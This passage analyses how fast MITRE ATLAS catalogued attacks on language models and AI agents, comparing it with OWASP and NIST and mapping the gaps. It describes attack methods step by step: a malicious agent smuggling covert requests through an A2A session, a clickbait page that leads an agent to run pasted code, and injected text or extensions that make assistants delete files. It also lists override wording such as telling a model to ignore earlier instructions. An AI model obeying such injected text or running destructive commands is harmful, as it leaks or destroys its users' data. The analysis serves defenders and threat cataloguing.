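The size of the error depends on how many attacks are missing and how long they have been public. Suppose five more attacks have each been public for over 13 months without an entry. Their final lags are unknown but must exceed 13 months, so they belong at the top end of the list. The median of the 15 values is then the eighth, which is 13 months instead of 11.5. The median therefore changes fairly little unless many attacks are missing.

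The bias is worse when comparing lags over time, because recent attacks are in the table only if MITRE added them quickly. This could explain why the median lag is 13 months for the seven attacks from before 2025 and 1 month for the three since then. An attack published in August 2025 could have a lag of at most 16 months by December 2026, and if MITRE takes two years to add an attack from 2025, that attack isn't in the table yet.

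For example, a table drawn up at the end of 2025 would have left out tool poisoning and listed only one attack from that year, with a lag of one month. Adding tool poisoning three months later would have raised the average lag for 2025 from one month to six.

### Why the entries took so long

The release schedule is one possible cause of the delay, since a finished entry has to wait for the next update. MITRE lists 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025. The gaps between them averaged about three months and ranged from one month to seven.

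To find how long a new attack would have had to wait for the next update, it isn't enough to halve the average gap, because more attacks come out during a long gap than during a short one. The expected wait is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total:

216 / (2 × 52) ≈ 2.1 months

The release schedule explains about two of the 11.5 months. MITRE could have published an entry during the rest of that time but didn't. Four updates came out between the first public demonstration of direct injection and the release that covered it. For memory poisoning there were also four, and for the image attack there were five.

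A better explanation is that MITRE mostly added entries in batches, when a partner was working on them. Microsoft worked on the October 2023 batch, and Zenity on those of March and September 2025. The delay before an attack got an entry therefore depended mostly on how soon the next batch came after the attack became public.

The retrieval entries, which came from Zenity Labs' own attack on Copilot, fit this account. *PoisonedRAG* became public six months before that attack and a year before the entries appeared, but there is no sign that it prompted MITRE to write anything. If Zenity had never attacked Copilot, the lag for poisoned documents might have been much longer than 13 months.

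The shortest lag of 2025 ran from August, when Rehberger's attack on GitHub Copilot became public, to September, when Modify AI Agent Configuration came out as one of 14 entries from Zenity and MITRE. The two organisations had presumably been preparing those entries for some time, so this one probably wasn't a response to Rehberger's attack. If the attack had become public in January, the lag would have been eight months.

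Another, simpler explanation for the delay before the October 2023 batch is that when Goodside posted the first examples, ChatGPT didn't exist and few companies had a product that prompt injection could harm. Interest grew quickly the next year. Greshake and colleagues presented indirect injection at the Black Hat security conference in summer 2023, and Willison (2023), in *18th August 2023*, recommended their paper as the most thorough review of such attacks so far. MITRE's entries followed about two months later.

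### Other catalogues

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, listed the basic attacks before MITRE did. Its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications put prompt injection first. OWASP (2023) dates that entry, which covered both direct and indirect injection, to 1 July 2023. MITRE created its own entries on 25 October, nearly four months later, according to its data file.

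The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was slower than both. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in January 2024, covered direct and indirect prompt injection.

| Catalogue | First covered both kinds of injection | Months after direct injection became public | Months after indirect injection became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | July 2023 | 10 | 5 |
| ATLAS | October 2023 | 13 | 8 |
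| NIST | January 2024 | 16 | 11 |

OWASP also warned about plugins before MITRE did. An even earlier draft of its list (OWASP, 2023) warned, under the heading of permission issues, that poor tracking of authorisation between plugins could allow indirect injection or "malicious plugin usage". The draft preceded the first full version of the list, which came out on 1 August, so the warning was public within about three months of Rehberger's plugin demonstration, while MITRE took five months.

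A list of ten risks is much easier to write than a catalogue of techniques, though, because each item can be broad and nobody has to break a case study into steps. It is also harder to extend. The revision history in OWASP (2024) shows no updates between version 1.1, in October 2023, and the 2025 list, published on 18 November 2024. MITRE published four updates in that time. The 2025 list did add an item on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which covers poisoned retrieval data. It appeared nine months after *PoisonedRAG* and four months before ATLAS had an entry for this.

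The comparison is hard to extend to the rest of the ten attacks because the catalogues divide the subject differently. Damianakis and Psounis found that the OWASP, NIST and MITRE schemes share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Memory poisoning might have its own entry in one catalogue and only a sentence within a broader entry in another, and such a sentence is often impossible to date.

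The delay was longer in ATT&CK, which MITRE also runs. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added a group of AI-focused techniques 49 months after Goodside's examples. It also added a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE had less reason to hurry with ATT&CK, since ATLAS already covered attacks on AI. ATT&CK also has a stricter standard of evidence, because its techniques are meant to come from what groups of attackers do. Version 20 documents 182 such groups and 61 of their campaigns.

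### Should a catalogue wait for evidence?

MITRE could reply that some delay is a good thing. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations, and in its ATLAS fact sheet it makes a similar promise about the case studies. Security teams have limited time, and a catalogue is useful mostly because someone has already worked out which attacks matter. If the catalogue listed every attack described in a paper, the teams would have to do that themselves.

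Waiting also gives MITRE time to understand an attack before naming it. MITRE later renamed or merged the entries it wrote quickly. It published LLM Plugin Compromise five months after the exploit and dropped that misleading name 23 months later. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool appeared within weeks of the OpenClaw add-on, and by the end of July 2026 MITRE had merged it into a broader entry. LLM Response Rendering, which appeared 23 months after the exploit, still has its original name.

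After these changes, a company that linked its alarms and test results to the old identifier has to find and update them all.

The case against waiting is that companies use ATLAS to decide what to defend against, and MITRE encourages them to. In July 2026 MITRE added a mitigation called AI Red Team (AML.M0035), which advises organisations to choose relevant attacker behaviour from ATLAS and build tests around it. MITRE had already added ATLAS techniques to Caldera, its software for rehearsing attacks, in 2023. Cunningham and Dotter describe further work of this kind, starting with rehearsals of prompt injection against company chatbots. A team that bases its tests on ATLAS will probably not test for an attack that has no entry.

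In the July 2026 data, MITRE labels only three of the ten attacks as realized, counting the entry that replaced the one for OpenClaw add-ons. The three are direct injection, tool poisoning and the publishing of poisoned tools. MITRE still labels the other seven as demonstrated. Even if a few of those labels are out of date, a catalogue limited to crimes would have left out most of these attacks until well after companies had deployed agents.

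MITRE applies a looser rule to ATLAS and accepts realistic demonstrations. This makes the long lags harder to defend, because the evidence often already existed by that standard. The image attack is the clearest example. MITRE used the ChatGPT plugin leak as a case study for its October 2023 entries and described how the attacker could steal the conversation history. The history got out through the image. MITRE therefore had a suitable case in its own catalogue for 18 months before it wrote an entry for the method.

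Embrace the Red's *New Important Instructions* (2023) lists seven products with this kind of leak, including Bing Chat, Google Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Discord. By November 2023 the makers of six had fixed it, and OpenAI had declined to fix ChatGPT. Several of the largest AI companies had dealt with the attack about a year and a half before ATLAS described it.

Those companies didn't need an entry, because Rehberger had told them about the problem directly, but developers of later products might have used one. Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data through an image in 2025, even though Microsoft had already fixed the same kind of leak in Bing Chat and Azure. The attack was still worth warning about, but an earlier entry might have changed nothing, because a company can know about an attack and still fail to stop it.

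The maturity labels MITRE introduced in September 2025 remove much of the conflict. MITRE can now publish an attack as feasible after a laboratory test and raise the label when someone shows that it works on a product. Readers who care only about proven attacks can filter out the rest. MITRE has begun to publish attacks at this earlier stage. Its July 2026 entry for tools that return malicious text (AML.T0110.002) is labeled feasible and cites a technical specification and two pages of OWASP guidance, but no incident.

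This system leaves little reason to hold back an entry for lack of evidence. The argument about names still partly holds, because a hasty entry can be just as badly worded with a "feasible" label as without one. But a badly worded warning is usually more useful than none, if MITRE corrects it promptly and keeps the old identifier pointing to the new entry.

### Monthly releases

In spring 2026 MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases, which Cunningham and Dotter say was meant to deliver updates faster. The dates in the data file are consistent with this schedule, with new entries or mitigations from April, June and July, and edits throughout the catalogue from late May.

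The new monthly schedule can shorten only the time a finished entry waits for the next update. That wait averages half a month, compared with about 2.1 months under the old schedule. If nothing else changed, the median lag would fall by roughly a month and a half, from 11.5 months to about 10.

The first entries under the new schedule are consistent with a modest improvement:

- AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114) covers malware that uses a public chatbot's website to exchange messages with an attacker. Check Point demonstrated this in February 2026 and MITRE created the entry on 30 June, a lag of four months.
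- Steal Web Session Cookie (AML.T0113) has the same date. It covers what Cybernews did to Lenovo's chatbot in August 2025, ten months before. ATT&CK already had a technique with the same name, so this entry mainly brought existing material into ATLAS.

Two entries can't establish a new average, and one of them is about as slow as the old one.

Monthly releases may speed up corrections more than new entries. MITRE took almost two years to rename Plugin Compromise, but it rewrote the flawed first version of AI Agent Tool Poisoning after four months. Faster corrections make it less risky to publish early. But companies have to keep up with a catalogue that can change every month, and a report that cites ATLAS without a version number may soon be hard to interpret.

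### Rapid response to OpenClaw

MITRE's fastest work so far was on OpenClaw. MITRE (2026) published its investigation on 9 February, and dates the four cases in it to between 25 January and 3 February:

| Case | Date | Days until the report |
|---|---|---|
| Control panels open to the internet | 25 January | 15 |
| Poisoned add-on | 26 January | 14 |
| Takeover through a single click | 1 February | 8 |
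| Remote control through prompt injection | 3 February | 6 |

The median for the incident report is 11 days. This isn't directly comparable to the 11.5 months for entries, because a report on a set of incidents is different from a permanent catalogue entry. MITRE would also have taken longer without the 2025 entries on agents to work from.

Some new entries came out of the work. MITRE created AI Agent (AML.T0108), which covers using someone's agent as a remote-controlled tool, on 30 January, four days before the date on HiddenLayer's demonstration of the technique (3 February). MITRE may have heard about the research before it was public, or its staff may have anticipated the technique from the first two cases. Rehberger had described it in 2024, so the idea did not depend on HiddenLayer's work. MITRE had begun writing entries within five days of the first case, which suggests that most of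 the usual lag is not time spent writing.

MITRE calls the investigation the first in a broader series on agents. OpenClaw was an easy choice because it was popular and security researchers had published several attacks on it within two weeks. MITRE still takes much longer to add attacks that attract less attention at the time. It added its case study of EchoLeak in June 2026, 13 months after the date it gives for the attack, and its summary of ZombieAgent in July, after ten months. Both attacks were on products with far more users than OpenClaw, and MITRE wrote both records after it had shown it could respond in days.

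## What the entries still left out

At the end of 2025, ATLAS had no specific entry for web pages that trick an agent into clicking, for deleting data through an agent's tools, for publishing a poisoned tool, or for attacks that pass from one agent to another. MITRE created some of these entries on 25 November 2025 but did not publish them until its first release of 2026: AI Agent Clickbait, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Attacks between agents are still missing. None of the techniques numbered AML.T0085 to AML.T0115 in MITRE's July 2026 data is about messages between agents.

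For each of these attacks, an analyst in 2025 could have used a broader entry, but it would have left something out.

| Attack | Entry added later | Maturity in July 2026 | Closest entry at the end of 2025 | What that entry left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an agent with a deceptive page | AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) | Demonstrated | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Misleading buttons and layouts that contain no instruction |
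| Poisoning data that an agent reads through a tool | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Feasible | RAG Poisoning | Sources outside a RAG index, such as a live database |
| Deleting data through an agent | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | Realized | AI Agent Tool Invocation | What the tool did |
| Publishing a poisoned tool | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0104), now part of AML.T0115 | Realized | AI Supply Chain Compromise | The attacker's preparation before anyone connects the tool |
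| Manipulating one agent through another | None found | — | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Which agent sent the text, and why the other trusted it |

A missing entry matters most if it would have changed what a defender does. The lack of an entry for AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning was a small gap because a company can protect a database that an agent searches much as it would protect a RAG index, by controlling who can write to it and recording where each item came from. The missing entry on publishing poisoned tools mattered mainly because ATLAS also had no entry for the poisoned tools themselves.

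Other 2026 entries cover attacks in which the attacker supplies the AI. Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) describes malware that uses a language model to write its commands, as malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 did with a model hosted on Hugging Face. Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) covers an intruder who starts an agent on the victim's systems and gives it a goal. MITRE labels both "realized". The 2025 agent entries mostly concerned attacks on an agent the victim already had, so a company with no agents could have wrongly concluded that none of them applied to it.

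### Attacks between agents

Companies increasingly split a job among several agents, for example one that reads documents, one that plans and one that makes payments. The agents usually exchange messages in ordinary language, so an attacker who controls an agent with few permissions may be able to use its messages to make another agent do something the first one can't.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack of this kind called agent session smuggling. It uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a popular protocol for connecting agents, which lets them remember earlier messages and hold a conversation. Suppose the building firm's assistant asks a supplier's agent for a quote, and the supplier's agent is malicious:

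1. The assistant opens a session and asks for the price of some bricks.
2. The supplier's agent replies normally, perhaps with a sensible question about quantities.
3. In a later reply, it includes a covert instruction, such as a request for the firm's other quotes.
4. If the assistant complies, the supplier's agent gets the data and then sends the price that the assistant asked for.

A malicious agent can change its approach after each reply from the victim's agent, while an attacker who plants a document has to guess beforehand how that agent will react.

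In 2025 an analyst could have recorded this attack as an indirect injection that poisoned a conversation thread. Those labels are accurate, but they omit that the text came from an agent the firm had chosen to deal with. That detail matters because the firm could limit what outside agents may ask for, or require a person to approve anything beyond the original request.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes research on "Agent-in-the-Middle" attacks, in which the attacker intercepts and changes messages between agents. Neither agent has to be malicious. If each agent signs its messages cryptographically, the recipient can detect the change. Signing wouldn't stop session smuggling, because the malicious agent would sign its own messages.

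The trust ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled also puts messages from sub-agents at the bottom, but models haven't always trusted them least. Nguyen and colleagues cite *The Dark Side of LLMs*, which reported success rates of 41.2% for direct injection, 52.9% for attacks through poisoned retrieval data, and 82.4% for requests from another agent. Some models that refused a malicious command from a person carried it out when it came from another agent.

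These percentages equal 7, 9 and 14 out of 17, so they are probably the share of models that the attack worked on at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. They can't be compared with the 3.2% success rate per attempt in the 2026 competition. Newer models may also be more resistant. Still, the difference between 7 models and 14 suggests that the sender mattered as well as the request.

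ATLAS covers parts of this problem. LLM Prompt Self-Replication describes text that spreads from one model to another, and the tactic Lateral Movement mentions that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. Zenity lists interactions between agents among the blind spots companies often find when they work through ATLAS. A company could easily miss these interactions, though, because it would have to think to apply general entries to its agents' conversations.

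### Deceptive pages and deleted files

AI Agent Clickbait concerns AI browsers and other agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent looks at a page, chooses what to click or type, and then looks at the result. An attacker can design a page so that the harmful action looks like the next step in the user's task:

1. A user asks the agent to download a supplier's catalogue.
2. The agent opens a page that the attacker has built, with a large button labelled as the download.
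3. The button leads to a notice that the file will open only after the user pastes a line of code into the computer's command window.
4. The agent copies the code and runs it.

The page doesn't have to contain anything addressed to a model, so a filter that looks for injected instructions might miss it. This is the best argument for a separate entry. A company would do better to require approval before the agent runs any code from a web page, and to run the agent in an isolated environment where that code can't reach anything valuable.

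Fake download buttons have fooled people for many years, so Zenity, which contributed the clickbait entry, exaggerates when it calls clickbait a new class of attack with no equivalent in traditional security. In Zenity's own example, a purchasing agent reads hidden instructions in a page's metadata, downloads a file and runs an internal tool on it. This is an indirect injection, which ATLAS had covered since 2023. MITRE's definition of clickbait includes both "prompt-like language" and visual cues, so analysts will probably file some ordinary injections under it.

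MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Clickbait* gives defenders little practical help, because it lists no digital objects for the technique, as with RAG Poisoning.

Data destruction was the more surprising omission. By October 2024, HiddenLayer had shown that text in a PDF could make Claude delete a user's files. Nguyen and colleagues also mention an incident in which Amazon's coding assistant, Q, ran destructive commands after a malicious extension turned on automatic approval for all its tools. In September 2025 MITRE added an entry for stealing data through an agent's tools, but didn't add one for destroying data until 2026.

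Theft and deletion need different defences. The building firm could prevent most theft by letting its assistant send email only to approved addresses, but the assistant could still delete the firm's invoices. To protect them, the firm would need to withhold permission to delete, or keep backups that the assistant can't reach. A team that planned its tests from the 2025 entries might have checked only whether an attacker could steal data.

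### Scoring ATLAS against 193 threats

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (December 2025) found gaps in how ATLAS covered agent coordination, attacks that use images or audio, and content safety. Cisco was presenting its own framework, so it had a reason to point out weaknesses in others. The criticism about agents was fair. The one about content safety was weaker, because ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, and a chatbot can produce harmful text without an attacker.

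Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure such gaps by scoring 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in nine categories that include memory poisoning, data leakage and the exploitation of trust. ATLAS scored 52.8%, which puts it fourth at best, behind the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, which came first with 65.3%, and at least two other frameworks. ATLAS also had the second-highest share of top marks, at 9.8%, so it seems to cover a few subjects in depth and many others lightly or not at all.

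The percentages are easy to misread. Each framework received one of three possible scores for each threat, and the researchers expected an average of at least 2. The results make most sense if the scores ran from 1 to 3 and each percentage is the average score divided by 3. ATLAS's average would then be about 1.58:

(19 × 3 + 75 × 2 + 99 × 1) / 193 ≈ 1.58

On this reading, ATLAS got the top score for about 19 threats, a middle score for 75 and the lowest score for 99. A framework that covered nothing would still score 33.3%. If the scale started at zero, ATLAS would score 29% and the OWASP project 48%. This would reconcile the study's scores with its statement that no framework covers most of any category.

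The score probably doesn't describe ATLAS as it stood at the end of 2025. Nguyen and colleagues refer to 14 tactics and the spring 2025 additions, but ATLAS already had 15 tactics by September, and they name none of the agent entries from that autumn. ATLAS would need 72 more points across the 193 threats to match the OWASP project. The autumn entries might add some of these, since AI Agent Context Poisoning alone is relevant to many of the memory threats.

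The list of threats also has problems. The researchers had a generative AI model examine an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems, and it produced about 1,700 possible threats. An expert certified by the chip company NVIDIA reviewed them, and the team organised the results into 193 main items. This is a good way to find threats that nobody has tried yet, but it gives an imagined threat the same weight as one that has already cost somebody money. A framework based on observed attacks is therefore bound to do badly.

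Some of the threats aren't attacks. In one, a mortgage lender's four agents keep separate logs, and a regulator needs 4.5 hours instead of half an hour to reconstruct each decision. That would be a problem for the lender, but ATLAS could be a complete catalogue of attacker behaviour without it.

The scoring was also generous in places. Nguyen and colleagues count the exploitation of trust between agents among the strengths of ATLAS, based partly on the email worm Morris II and partly on two general entries, Impersonation and Masquerading. An analyst could stretch those entries to include an agent that pretends to be another agent, but neither entry covers how to check an agent's identity or what to do when a genuine agent turns malicious. The study is decent evidence that ATLAS was incomplete for multi-agent systems, but its ranking is too uncertain to justify choosing one framework over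 another.

### Sorting injections by how attackers build them

A catalogue can also seem to have a gap because it sorts attacks differently from another catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas, a classification with no connection to MITRE, and used it to compare 44 earlier schemes. PIAtlas sorts injections only by how the text gets the model to follow it, not by how the injection reaches the model or what the attacker wants.

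It has six classes, each based on something that affects whether a model acts on an instruction. ATLAS has a close match for only some of them.

| What the attacker manipulates | Example | Closest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions | LLM Prompt Injection in general |
| The apparent source | Imitating a system prompt or a retrieved document | False RAG Entry Injection, for retrieved documents |
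| How easily a filter can read the text | Encoding the request | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| The reason to comply | Claiming that the matter is urgent | No separate entry |
| The situation | Giving the model a role to play | No separate entry, though LLM Jailbreak mentions role-play |
| The form of the response | Forbidding the model to refuse | No separate entry |

Most ATLAS injection entries don't describe the wording of the injection. Direct and Indirect describe how it is delivered, Self-Replication describes a goal, and Prompt Crafting describes a stage of preparation. An analyst might therefore use different ATLAS entries for the same wording in an email, a tool description and a message from another agent, while in PIAtlas it would stay in the same class.

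ATLAS covers text that misrepresents its source better than some other catalogues do. Damianakis and Psounis call this structural spoofing, and in their comparison ATLAS names a form of it while NIST and OWASP don't. They found spoofing in 76% of the attack templates they sampled from one competition where attackers could adapt their prompts. Most attempts in such contests fail, so this figure shows what attackers tried, not how often it worked. It still supports MITRE's decision to give spoofing an entry, but suggests that the entry, which covers fake search results, is too narrow. HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, for example, imitated the markers around other parts of the context.

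Whether the missing classes matter depends on the defender's job. A defender who sets an agent's permissions can mostly ignore them. If the software blocks outgoing email once untrusted text enters the context, the block applies whether the text contains a plea, a threat or a fake system prompt.

The ATLAS entries don't distinguish injections by their wording, a distinction that people who build filters or test models especially need. A team could test emails, web pages and documents, and so cover every channel in ATLAS, while using the same kind of wording each time. The simulation template from the 2026 agent competition manipulates the situation, but an analyst using ATLAS would record it as an indirect injection, like thousands of less successful attempts. Damianakis and Psounis found that common benchmarks also leave some kinds of wording untested, and that attackers in LLMail-Inject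 favoured kinds the benchmarks underrepresent.

PIAtlas presents its six classes as a hypothesis, and real attacks usually combine several. In a test of the classes, software sorted 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets into groups of similar texts without using the class labels. With the best settings, the groups matched the classes about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The classes therefore reflect real differences in the text, but their boundaries aren't sharp.

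Damianakis and Psounis treat both injection between agents and poisoned tools as new channels for familiar attack wording. ATLAS still has good reason to cover injection between agents, because a filter on incoming email doesn't check the messages agents send each other.

### The cost of more entries

Adding an entry for every gap would make ATLAS harder to use. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 by May 2026, according to AICSR. That raised the number of pairs an analyst could in principle confuse from 2,145 to 5,050. Most pairs look nothing alike, but many of the new entries resemble older ones.

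The Postmark theft shows how quickly the work of classifying an attack can grow. In September 2025 an analyst could have described it fairly well with AI Supply Chain Compromise and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. By the end of July 2026, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull and AI Agent Tool Poisoning also applied. Rug Pull is a useful warning to companies to review updates as well as new tools. But each extra label takes time to learn, and two analysts are less likely to agree on five labels than on two.

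Felipe Penha argues on his website that ATLAS can also overwhelm companies that only build applications on a commercial language model, because many of its techniques concern training data and older kinds of models that these companies don't control. MITRE's data marks which kinds of system each technique applies to, so a team can leave out the techniques for predictive AI and shorten the list further with the maturity filter. Neither method helps an analyst choose between RAG Poisoning and AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which both apply to agents.

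MITRE could probably merge those two without much loss. Attacks between agents deserve an entry, perhaps with sub-techniques for a malicious partner and for messages altered in transit, because companies need different defences against them. The wording of an injection would work better as an extra field in each case study, like the maturity label MITRE already gives techniques. An analyst could then record that an attack used spoofing, whichever channel it came through, without adding to the matrix.
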